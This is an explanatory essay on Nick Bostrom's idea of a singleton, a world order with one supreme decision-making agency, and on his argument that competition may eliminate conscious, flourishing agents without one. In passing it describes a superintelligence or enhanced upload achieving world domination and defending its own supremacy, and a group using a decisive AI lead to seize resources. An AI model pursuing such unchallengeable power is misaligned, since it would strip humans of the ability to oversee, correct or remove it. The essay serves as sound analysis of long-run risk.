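# Should there be a singleton? One supreme power, or competition that may eliminate the agents we value

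## What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it the political sense in informal remarks in 2002, which he wrote up three years later. The idea interests people who think about the very long run because a single power might be able to settle several of the problems they worry about (arms races, a scramble for the resources of space, competition that rewards the wrong kinds of creature). People disagree about whether a singleton is desirable, and they often have very different kinds of singleton in mind.

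### The definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) lists two powers that the agency at the top would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

Both are abilities, so a singleton that never levied a tax would still be a singleton, as long as it could levy one and nobody could stop it. The ability to fend off threats is probably the harder one to have. A government that officially ruled every country, but could not keep a province from seceding or a general from seizing the capital, would lack it. The United Nations is far from being a singleton, because it cannot disarm a great power or redraw its borders. The present world is multipolar, meaning that it has several independent powers at the highest level and none of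 them can dictate terms to all the rest.

The size of the domain also matters. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach. A colony within reach could attack the government on Earth, outgrow it, or refuse its orders, so there would be at least two powers at the highest level. By the same reasoning, the universe could hold many singletons at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

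A singleton can have colonies as long as they are not independent. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggests how a singleton might settle other stars and remain a singleton. It would give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law requiring the colonizer's offspring to have the same desire. It would also delay wide settlement until it had the technology to make defection very unlikely. Bostrom regards this as fundamentally a technical problem, though he grants that it may seem daunting.

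### Kinds of singleton

The familiar examples are political. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a stable alliance of leading powers whose members could not leave or turn on one another.

A friendly superintelligence would also be a singleton if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would what Bostrom calls a "transcending upload", a human mind that achieves world domination after being copied onto a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. A singleton need not be friendly. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that a singleton need not support a civilization and might obliterate one on coming to power.

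Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have nobody in charge. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense, and so as a singleton. But shared values make many agents into one only when they give everyone a common aim, meaning a state of the world that they all want. If everyone on Earth came to care above all about their own wealth, they would share a value in one sense, but they would fight over money.

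The other is a moral code that enforces itself. It could spread like this:

1. The code tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers.
2. Enough agents adopt it that this treatment is worth having.
3. Followers can tell who complies, and can withhold the benefits from those who do not.
4. Holdouts now have a selfish reason to join, and eventually everyone does.

Bostrom requires a universally adopted code to also be prescriptive enough that society as a whole behaves in a coordinated, goal-directed way. A code that required only politeness to fellow members could be adopted worldwide without changing any war or arms race. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes humanity as a singleton if it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent".

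A republic, a tyrant and a moral code could each be a singleton. Bostrom treats their shared ability to solve global coordination problems as the essential property. These are situations in which everyone would do better if all acted together but each has a reason to act otherwise. He thinks that species with this ability may in the long run develop very differently from species without it, and that this justifies having one word for such different arrangements. But two people can use the word correctly and mean very different things. A defender of "a singleton" may have in mind a minimal set of laws that stops wars, and a critic may have in mind a dictator with perfect surveillance.

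### One authority, many ways of life

A singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents pursuing their own different goals, as a liberal democratic state does now. The inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide the singleton's own goals. A superintelligent machine in this role might be almost undetectable in daily life. It might guarantee security, carry out a few other minimal tasks of government, and leave the rest alone. It might use evolutionary algorithms to increase the diversity inside its borders, if diversity helped it reach its goals.

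Bostrom warns in particular against picturing a singleton as a very large human bureaucracy, with the rigidity, inefficiency and tendency to expand its own powers that people associate with bureaucracies. Some singletons would have these faults, but others might not. An ordinary world government is only one of many types.

However much variety a singleton permits, by definition it must keep the ability to step in if some internal development starts to threaten its constitution. Bostrom sees this as an advantage, because a singleton that can intervene later need not ban novelty and experiment in advance. A reader who distrusts the authority will find this less reassuring, since even people who live exactly as they please for a thousand years will do so under a power they cannot remove by force.

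### Will one form, would it be good, should anyone build it?

These are different questions, and arguments about singletons go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Whether a singleton will form is a separate question from whether it would be good. A person can think a singleton is nearly certain and dread it, or think it would be wonderful but will never happen. Evidence about history or technology can help predict whether one will form, but it doesn't settle whether that outcome would be good.

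Whether a singleton would be good depends on what kind it is and what the alternative would be. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, as one would expect of a category that includes both a world republic and a world dictatorship. A mediocre world government may be better than a multipolar world sliding into nuclear war, but much worse than a multipolar world at peace.

Even if a singleton were the only way to avoid an ultimate catastrophe, Bostrom writes, it would be "a separate question" which policies to promote now. A nation that tried to create a singleton by force, while its opponents still had significant power, might start a war that a singleton could have prevented. People who set out to found a world republic may also end up with a dictatorship. Bostrom adds that trying to *prevent* a singleton can have downsides and risks too, in some situations. So someone can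 consistently believe that a good singleton would be the best future available and still oppose every current proposal to create one.

### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. He gives reasons for this view but no numerical probability.

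One reason to expect a singleton is historical. People have organized themselves on a larger and larger scale, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now into regional alliances, multinational organizations and structures of international governance. Bostrom cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999) for this trend, which would end in a single unit if it continued far enough. This evidence seems only suggestive, because past mergers were among groups that had outside rivals, and fear of those rivals was often a reason to merge. The last step, from a few powers to one, would have to happen without that motive.

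A singleton could also arise without any agreement, if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). The agency could then use its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up, especially in the technologies that mattered for its own security.

A singleton could also come about because people wanted one. If some global problems can't be solved without a singleton and become more pressing, support for one could grow gradually. A catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, which he considers the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both came directly out of world wars. He also allows that enlightened resistance might make a singleton less likely if the disadvantages of creating one outweighed the benefits.

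Finally, a singleton might be permanent if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Because the hypothesis has no deadline, even a small chance of forming a permanent singleton would add up if it stayed steady. If, to use an invented figure, a multipolar world had a 1 percent chance of becoming a singleton in any given century, and singletons never dissolved, the chance that the world was still multipolar would be about 37 percent after ten thousand years and under 1 percent after fifty thousand. Anyone who rejects the hypothesis therefore has to explain why the chance would fall towards zero (perhaps because settlers get beyond one another's reach, or because defence becomes much easier than attack) or why singletons would break up again.

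Technology could make a singleton easier or harder to form. Bostrom suggests that improved surveillance, including reliable lie detection, might make it easier, as might mind control, better communications and artificial intelligence. Cryptography might make it harder, especially as more of life and the economy moves online, because people who can keep secrets from a central authority are harder to control. He says this would hinder only singletons that rely on strong central control. Encryption seems unlikely to prevent one that arises from a convergence of values.

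### Selection, and the agents it may or may not favour

Much of the case for a singleton rests on natural selection, which requires three conditions: individuals vary, they pass on their traits at least roughly to their offspring, and some traits go with more offspring than others. When all three hold, the traits that go with faster multiplication become more common, without anyone intending it. Small differences are enough, given time. If two kinds of creature start in equal numbers and one grows by 2 percent a year and the other by 3, the faster kind makes up about 73 percent of the total after a century. After five centuries it makes up more than 99 percent, even though the slower kind has itself grown some twenty-thousandfold. The process doesn't depend on genes, and Bostrom also applies it to customs, forms of organization and copies of minds on computers. He mentions the Hutterites,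 an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control and whose women had nine children on average, in figures from 1953. The fitness function describes how a kind's rate of multiplication depends on its traits and surroundings. Laws and taxes are part of it: a heavy tax on large families would change which sorts of family spread.

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for those that keep consciousness and the activities that make life worth living, such as humour, love, art, games, philosophy and friendship, even where these do not help them compete. A *fitness-maximizer* puts everything into its own growth or reproduction. Hardly any living human is one. Bostrom remarks that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably do best by donating all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and most men have no such ambition. Eudaemonic agents do not by definition grow or reproduce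 more slowly than fitness-maximizers, and our taste for love and play was adaptive in our evolutionary past. Bostrom's argument for a singleton starts from the possibility that this taste will stop being adaptive, in which case only a power without rivals could change the fitness function for everybody.

### One leader in AI, or several?

AI development looks multipolar for now. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. It found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and that 17 models then held the top spot up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones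 by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six on a stricter test. The true gap may be larger because companies do not always release their most capable models. These findings do not settle whether AI development will stay multipolar. The index measures how well models do on tests, whereas a singleton needs the power to stop its rivals. A lead of seven weeks could become decisive if AI systems began to improve their successors quickly enough, and several companies can also come under the control of one government.

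## The argument that without a singleton the agents we value lose out

The main argument for a singleton is that competition could slowly eliminate the agents we value. Civilization might keep getting richer and more complex while the creatures who could enjoy it disappear, because other kinds of agent multiply faster. Bostrom makes this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that competition is leading to this outcome or that it isn't, but he argues that if this is the default course, only a singleton could change it.

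He was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing better things because it has so far.

### The argument in steps

1. Left alone, competition will favour agents that lack consciousness, or that have given up the activities that make life worth living, over eudaemonic agents. (Bostrom supposes this for the sake of argument.)
2. Some of these faster-growing agents will exist, because nobody can prevent all of them by acceptable means.
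3. If nobody intervenes, they will take an ever larger share of the world's resources, and eudaemonic agents will die out or end up with almost nothing by comparison.
4. Either outcome would be a disaster.
5. The only remaining way to avoid it is to change the fitness function, so that eudaemonic agents have at least some part of the economy in which nobody grows faster than they do.
6. Individuals acting separately in a free market will not reliably bring this change about.
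7. A power that makes the change inside its own borders will fall behind rivals that don't.
8. A singleton has no rivals, so it could make the change and keep it in force.

**Conclusion:** If the default course of competition is bad, then in the long run only a singleton can save the agents we value.

In this argument, a singleton is necessary but not sufficient to protect the agents we value. A world dictator might have no interest in protecting art and friendship, or might set taxes that wiped them out faster than competition would. Someone can also accept every later step of the argument and still see no need for a singleton, if they think competition will favour conscious and playful creatures.

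### Mindless outsourcers, and all work and no fun

Bostrom offers two scenarios to show how the default course could be bad. One, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, begins when people can upload their minds. A technician would freeze a brain, slice and scan it, work out how the neurons connect, and run a model of it on a computer. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Later, researchers learn to isolate single modules of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so standards spread.

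An upload that needs its accounts done can rent an excellent arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own mediocre one. It can also hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and, eventually, an executive module to scan its goals and run its affairs. Each purchase makes sense. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, but they get less done and lose ground to uploads that buy everything in. The process may end with a very productive network of modules and no persons left.

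Bostrom thinks it quite possible that nobody in this network would be conscious. Multinational corporations and nation states are extremely complex, yet we generally assume that they have no experiences beyond those of the people in them. We also see nothing wrong with deleting a piece of code, or with a surgeon removing a damaged module from a brain to help the rest of it. So there can be complexity above and below the level of a mind with no welfare of its own. Bostrom calls a world with only these kinds of complexity an uninhabited society. He thinks it would be bad because its machines had no welfare of their own, not because they had replaced biological humans, since a mind on silicon can in his view matter as much as a mind on neurons. The comparisons with corporations, code and brain modules show that an uninhabited society is conceivable, but they are weak evidence about what a colony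 of mental modules would feel, and there is no agreed theory of consciousness to settle the question.

Bostrom also grants that outsourcing might stop early. An arithmetic module might work well only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular executive module, in which case the most efficient bundle could be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this. Human-sized minds may be efficient only because biological brains can't swap or copy parts at will.

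The other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, does not depend on any view about consciousness, because everyone stays conscious. The most competitive way to live turns out to be drab, repetitive, intense work, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". A taste for jokes, sex, sport and conversation helped our ancestors but may not help our successors. Some of this behaviour probably evolved as a display of fitness that used up resources, and Bostrom doubts that such displays would survive once an auditor could check a person's qualities directly. The scenario assumes only that leisure uses resources without bringing a competitive benefit that makes up for them, which seems much easier to grant than a market in detached pieces of mind.

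### Why present wealth may not last

Both scenarios seem at odds with the last two centuries, in which people have grown richer while having fewer children. Bostrom attributes this to an "evolutionary disequilibrium" in human nature, meaning that our desires evolved in different surroundings and don't lead us to have as many descendants as we now could. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any extra ones alive.

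If technology and social organization somehow stayed as they are now, selection would close this gap. People would come to want children for their own sake, or to feel a strong aversion to birth control. The spread of a culture that prized large families might bring this about sooner than genetic change would.

Biology also limits population growth. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and slow reproduction has made that easy. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less.

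Suppose the number of uploads doubled every week while the economy doubled every year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. After ten weeks there would be 1,024 times as many uploads and an economy about 14 percent larger, so average income would be roughly one nine-hundredth of its starting level. In practice copying would slow before then, because new copies could not pay for the hardware they ran on, and income would settle near the minimum an upload needs to exist. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would go bankrupt very quickly.

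Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep wages down. On this account, he was wrong about the last two hundred years only because our desires and our biology limited population growth, and technology could remove both limits.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a further reason to think our period is unusual. Technology has been changing so fast that selection has had little time to work on institutions. A practice that is slightly inefficient under one technology can survive because the technology changes before competitors have eliminated it. If technical progress eventually slows or stops, the same practices may remain advantageous for a very long time, and small disadvantages will begin to matter. Assadi also points out that income per person cannot rise forever if there is a limit to the wealth people can extract from a given stock of resources.

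In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the writer Scott Alexander describes the same danger as a "multipolar trap", a competition in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing some other value, so eventually everyone sacrifices it. He says that spare resources, physical limits and coordination help hold these traps back, but argues that technology will weaken all of them. Bostrom is more hopeful about coordination, which he thinks surveillance and lie detection might make easier. If Alexander is right, technology will make a singleton both more necessary and harder to achieve.

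Agents living on subsistence incomes might still enjoy their lives. Most people in history were poor, and they danced and told jokes. But poor agents have less to spare for anything that doesn't help them survive, so a small difference in efficiency can decide which agents remain.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom describes two ways that fitness-maximizers might outcompete eudaemonic agents. The eudaemonic agents might gradually lose what they own until they die out. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero.

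Some arithmetic shows how these differ. The figures here are invented. Suppose that the world has 100 units of resources and that fitness-maximizers own 1 of them. Their holdings grow at a continuous rate of 3 percent a year. Eudaemonic agents own the other 99 units, and their holdings grow at 2 percent. After *t* years the ratio of fitness-maximizers' holdings to eudaemonic holdings is

(1/99) × e^(0.01*t*).

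The two sides own equal amounts when this ratio reaches 1, after ln(99)/0.01 years, or about 460. After another 460 years, the fitness-maximizers own 99 percent of the total.

| Years from the start | Eudaemonic share | Eudaemonic holdings if resources keep expanding | Eudaemonic holdings if the total stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| 200 | 93% | about 5,400 | 93 |
| 460 | 50% | about 980,000 | 50 |
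| 700 | 8% | about 119 million | 8 |
| 920 | 1% | about 9.7 billion | 1 |

While resources expand, eudaemonic agents keep getting richer. By the time their share has fallen to 1 percent, they own almost a hundred million times as much as they did at the start. Once the total stops growing, one side can gain only what the other loses. A kind of agent then expands only if its rate is above the overall average. At the halfway point the average is 2.5 percent, so eudaemonic holdings, with a rate of 2 percent, shrink by half a percent a year, and later by nearly 1 percent a year.

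Expansion can't continue at these rates forever. Bostrom notes that even if we colonized space in every direction at the speed of light, our resources would increase only roughly as the square of time, whereas a population can grow exponentially. After *t* years, resources increasing as the square of time grow at a rate of 2/*t* a year, which is less than 1 percent after two centuries. So in this example eudaemonic agents would eventually start to decline in absolute terms even though civilization was still spreading.

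The timing depends almost entirely on the gap between the two rates. If both rates were a hundred times higher, as they might be among uploads that copy themselves at will, the two sides would hold equal resources after 4.6 years. The starting share matters much less. If fitness-maximizers began with a millionth of all resources instead of a hundredth, they would take about 1,380 years to draw level at the original rates and about 14 years at the higher ones.

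But unequal growth alone takes nothing away from anyone. The outcome in the last column of the table requires resources to change hands, through sale, theft, taxation or war. Bostrom says in a note that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the loss to resources that the eudaemonic agents never owned. If they never sold and their rights lasted forever, they could live on what they originally owned while everything else went to others. Bostrom questions whether they could hold off far more powerful neighbours in the long run.

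He thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they could, because the fitness-maximizers would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. People may reasonably disagree with him. Someone who judges the future by how much good it contains could be delighted with the expanding case, which has vastly more flourishing than there has ever been, while someone who compares it with how much good was possible will see a loss of 99 percent. Extinction is bad by both standards, but predicting it requires the extra assumption that the faster-growing agents will get hold of what the slower ones already have.

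Bostrom also rejects the idea that the winners deserve the resources because they are fitter. He argues that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than mammals, but nobody would think this made the outcome good.

### Preventing the competitors from arising

If the default course is bad, Bostrom sees only two possible solutions: stopping non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or changing the fitness function so that eudaemonic traits win.

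Preventing new kinds of agents from arising would take more than error-free copying, which advanced creatures could probably achieve. An upload might combine borrowed modules with effects nobody foresaw. Another might enhance its memory or install a new emotion and come out with different priorities. Growing up or encountering a new idea can also turn a person into something no one could have predicted at conception. To rule out all of these changes, a society would have to ban personal experiment and enhancement and forbid any reorganization of itself. Bostrom thinks such a fossilized world would be undesirable in its own right.

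Prevention may also come too late. Surely some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make as many copies as possible, and gladly give up leisure to get ahead. Prevention would succeed only if all of these people disappeared from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen.

He still gives prevention a supporting role. For instance, governments might ban building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values, where the harm is clear and easy to avoid. The growth example suggests why such bans would only delay the outcome. Cutting the fitness-maximizers' initial holdings ten-thousandfold, from a hundredth of the total to a millionth, only triples the time they need to catch up.

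### Changing what pays

Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes are already part of the fitness function, so they partly determine who counts as weak. Bostrom therefore thinks it would be misleading to describe a policy favouring eudaemonic agents as help for the weak.

The crudest policy would be to ban outsourcing, but this would be expensive, since by assumption outsourcing is the most efficient way to do a lot of useful work. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. People would then still outsource the tasks where outsourcing saved the most, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

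In the growth example, the tax could be small. Suppose each side owns half of everything. A yearly tax of 0.5 percent on the fitness-maximizers' holdings, paid to the eudaemonic agents, would bring both sides to 2.5 percent growth, so each would keep its half. Collecting the tax forever would be harder, because the fitness-maximizers would be better off without it.

The policy can leave fitness-maximizers in place. Many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless, and some would be very useful, much as other species are useful to humans now. Bostrom wants to maximize, or at least keep above zero, the total resources that eudaemonic agents own. Robots that felt nothing and owned property could lower the eudaemonic share of resources and still be good for eudaemonic agents, if they made the whole economy bigger. The agents to worry about are those that would reduce the total room for eudaemonic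 life.

### Why a free market would not do it

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people would strike the right balance between investment and eudaemonic life without a subsidy. An economist might object that people who value love and philosophy can spend their own money on them, and that we don't normally tax investment to encourage people to consume more today. On this view, free individuals would invest in mindless but productive enterprises and spend the returns on a good life.

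The most obvious way the agents we value could lose out is robbery. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might seize property in a coup, in a long series of small assaults, or quietly, by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Each side could steal from the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain on balance. No existing property right covers the unclaimed resources of space, which could go to whoever got there fastest.

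Eudaemonic agents might also stop being eudaemonic. Their values will last only if the agents never die and never change their minds, or if they pass them on intact to nearly all their offspring. If some of the agents or their children steadily adopt other values, an equal number of other agents would have to become eudaemonic to make up for the loss. Perfect protection of property would not prevent this loss, because heirs with different values could still put their inheritance to other uses, such as turning a family estate into a factory.

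The remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, one that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give up $1,000 to know that there will still be laughter in ten thousand years, and that $100 from each would secure it. Each can see that their $100 is a millionth of the fund and will almost certainly make no difference, so each spends it on something else, and what they all wanted doesn't happen. An assurance contract, under which nobody pays unless enough others do, might help with a group of this size, but it would help less if the contributors included everyone alive and the payments had to continue for thousands of years.

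Some of these considerations are stronger than others. The threat of robbery would fade if defence were much easier than attack, and value drift would fade if minds could reliably preserve what they cared about. The free-rider problem would remain in both cases, but it would matter less. People who kept their property and values would go on living good lives for their own sake, so eudaemonic life would survive as a by-product.

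### Why a local power would not be enough

Ordinary governments solve free-rider problems with taxes. So why couldn't one country, or one planet, protect eudaemonic life inside its own borders?

Bostrom answers that selection would then act on the powers themselves. Even if a local power controlled its internal competition perfectly, it would still be competing with other powers. Unless its policies also happened to maximize its productivity, it would grow more slowly than a power that cared only about growth. The government whose tax holds the two kinds of agent at half and half has an economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year. A rival of the same size that consists entirely of fitness-maximizers grows at 3 percent. The rival is ten times as large after 460 years and about a hundred times as large after 920. If both growth rates were a hundred times higher, it would become a hundred times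 as large in a little over nine years. The protective power then becomes marginal, loses a war, or repeals its policies to keep up.

It might repeal them long before that. A government that expected to lose in a century would have a reason to cut back on festivals and philosophy departments now, while it was still strong. Rivals who expected it to do so would have less reason to hold back themselves. Competition could therefore shape policy almost immediately, even if selection would need many generations to produce the same result.

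A singleton has no rivals, so it can give up some growth every year for the sake of things it values without being overtaken.

The argument's political conclusion depends mostly on this step, which is open to challenge. It assumes that protecting good lives slows growth and that a larger rival can use its size against a smaller one. A slow-growing power that could defend its territory with few resources would lose share but keep what it had. Assadi therefore lists strong coordination among several powers and a strong advantage for defenders, along with world government, as conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future.

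Bostrom imagines a war that ends in a permanent alliance with some eudaemonic agents on the winning side, but he counts the alliance as a kind of singleton. If every arrangement that can permanently restrain competition is a singleton, then it is true by definition that only a singleton can do so. A broader definition makes the conclusion easier to defend but less useful for deciding what to build.

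### The rise of agriculture

Assadi offers farming as an example of competition pushing people into a way of life they would not have chosen. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers, so they could support more people on it. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died, or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, since nobody had been in a position to decide.

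Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The term covers more than Bostrom's bad scenarios, because such a future might turn out well.

Farming coincided with faster growth. Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that in early human prehistory it took about a million years for productive capacity to rise enough to support an extra million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after farming had spread, the same increase took two centuries. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* notes that a settled life also shortens the interval between births, which favours population growth.

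The evidence on health comes mostly from skeletons, and much of it supports the gloomy account. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that researchers in the 1980s linked the move to farming with shorter adults and more signs of bone disease, and that later work has largely confirmed the loss of height. It attributes these changes to a greater risk of famine, a narrower range of nutrients, and settlements where infections spread more easily. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas.

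There are many exceptions. In some regions height stayed about the same or rose, and in others it rose slightly at first and then fell over a long period. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that farmers and hunter-gatherers in many places differed less in body size, diet and infectious disease than older accounts suggested. The harm was not necessarily permanent either. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, describes stunted growth followed by six thousand years of gradual recovery.

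Skeletons are also a poor guide to how good a life was. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* points out that farmers' weaker bones need not have broken more often, if the bones were still strong enough for the loads they carried. Its evidence from living people is closer to what Bostrom cares about. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less sedentary leisure. Children in farming societies generally start work earlier than hunter-gatherer children. This looks like a mild version of all work and no fun, although modern Agta are an uncertain guide to people who lived ten thousand years ago.

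The cause is also in some doubt. Assadi describes competition between communities as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, but it isn't the only one. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* describes a process that took several thousand years and began with individuals gathering wild cereals. It says that farming then spread from the Near East partly because ideas travelled, but much more because people were reacting to changes in the climate. So people may have made many of the individual choices freely and for good reasons, without anyone choosing the world they produced together.

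Farming is good evidence that a way of life can spread across the world because it supports more people, even where it makes many of them less healthy, and without anyone wanting that result. It is much weaker evidence for Bostrom's scenarios, because farmers remained conscious and kept music, friendship and religion. Competition made some things worse for a long time, but it did not eliminate the kind of creature that could benefit when things improved, and the farmers' descendants eventually became far richer than any hunter-gatherer.

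### How *Superintelligence* restates the argument

Bostrom returned to the subject ten years later, in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), on worlds where advanced AI arrives and no single agent takes over. His concern about selection is the same, but he reaches it through the labour market. *Superintelligence 17*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarizes the opening steps. Suppose cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are secure. Human wages then fall to roughly the cost of running the substitutes, which may be less than a human needs to live on. All income goes to the owners of capital. People who own some become very rich, and the rest depend on charity or redistribution.

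Population growth then threatens even this wealth. If every new human, upload or AI system receives resources from a common pool, the kinds that reproduce most will spread until resources run short. The 2014 version includes a solution that the 2004 paper did not develop, which is to require parents to endow their offspring from their own funds. Someone who made a thousand copies would then have to divide one fortune among them, and those who reproduced more cautiously would lose nothing.

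*Superintelligence 18* summarises the chapter's account of working life among digital minds. Employers might copy an upload for a single task and switch the copy off afterwards, and selection might produce workers who liked serving. Bostrom leaves open whether they would be happy, since happiness might or might not make them work harder. In the long run they might outsource so much of their thinking that they were hardly individuals, and they might lose consciousness if it didn't help them earn wages. Bostrom calls the result a "Disneyland with no children", a phrase Raemon (2022) quotes in *Takeoff & Takeover*. This could happen even if nobody wanted to multiply, as long as employers kept copying whichever workers were cheapest and best.

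*Superintelligence 18* disputes part of this. Bostrom had pictured most biological humans as idle and very poor, living off meagre savings and unable to afford the best technology. The post replies that humans with some capital would do quite well, provided they kept most of it and didn't have too many children, and it doesn't consider those risks very large. This is a fair objection to the forecast of human poverty, but it does less to answer the worry about selection, because comfortable human investors could still own a shrinking part of an economy in which nobody else was conscious.

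In the discussion under the post, one reader proposed a way to prevent overpopulation while still allowing copying. The law would treat an upload and all its copies as one citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a fixed share of the economy as income. A lineage could make as many copies as it liked, but it would have to support them. Another reader asked how a lineage that spent its income on living well would defend its share against lineages that spent everything on military, political or other competition. The proposer replied that he was assuming a monopoly of power that enforced the law. The response was that any system is feasible with such a monopoly, and "you're back to a singleton scenario".

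## Other dangers a singleton could remove

Competition that eliminates the agents we value is one of four problems Bostrom thinks may be unsolvable without a singleton. The others are arms races, a race for space that uses up the resources at stake, and the extreme inequality that could follow if one group gained a decisive technological lead. Someone who finds uploads and mental modules too speculative could still want a singleton because of arms races, which have already happened.

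### Arms races

An arms race is costly even if it never leads to war. If two equal rivals both double their military spending, neither becomes safer relative to the other, and both have less money for everything else. Each would gladly return to its old budget, but only if the other did too.

The obvious example is the Cold War, which Bostrom discusses in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The two superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Eliminating all or most of them would have greatly reduced a danger that both sides acknowledged, and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

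Whether an arms race ends in war depends partly on the technology. By the mid-1960s each superpower could hit back after a surprise attack, and submarines helped because the enemy was thought to be unable to find them all. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived almost unharmed. Two governments that both wanted peace might then have gone to war because each feared that the other was about to attack.

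A race also gives people a reason to take risks they would otherwise refuse. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. But such calculations can go wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Bostrom imagines that the atomic bomb project's leaders had found a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't. A singleton would have no rival, so it wouldn't face that pressure.

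### One group with a decisive lead

One state, company or individual might be the first to build superintelligence, and might use it to take most of the world's resources or to harm everyone else. Bostrom points out that the winner might well become a singleton. So he is comparing two kinds of singleton here, one that a group imposes after winning and one set up in advance, which could share the benefits more fairly.

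Agreeing in advance makes sense because nobody yet knows who will win. If ten countries had equal chances, each would choose between a guaranteed tenth of an enormous fortune and a 10 percent chance of all of it. Most people would surely take the tenth, since the first few trillion dollars do far more for a country than the last few. But a country that thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning would have much less reason to sign. Such an agreement is therefore easiest to reach early, although few people then believe it matters.

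### Alexander's traps

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* describes the general form of these problems. In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profit. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, they all earn nothing again.

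The farmers are in one of Alexander's multipolar traps. Each competitor sacrifices something they value to get ahead, but once everyone has done so, nobody is ahead and the thing they sacrificed is gone. The same thing happens at the next chance to get ahead. This can happen even if no competitor is stupid or wicked and they all see exactly where it is going.

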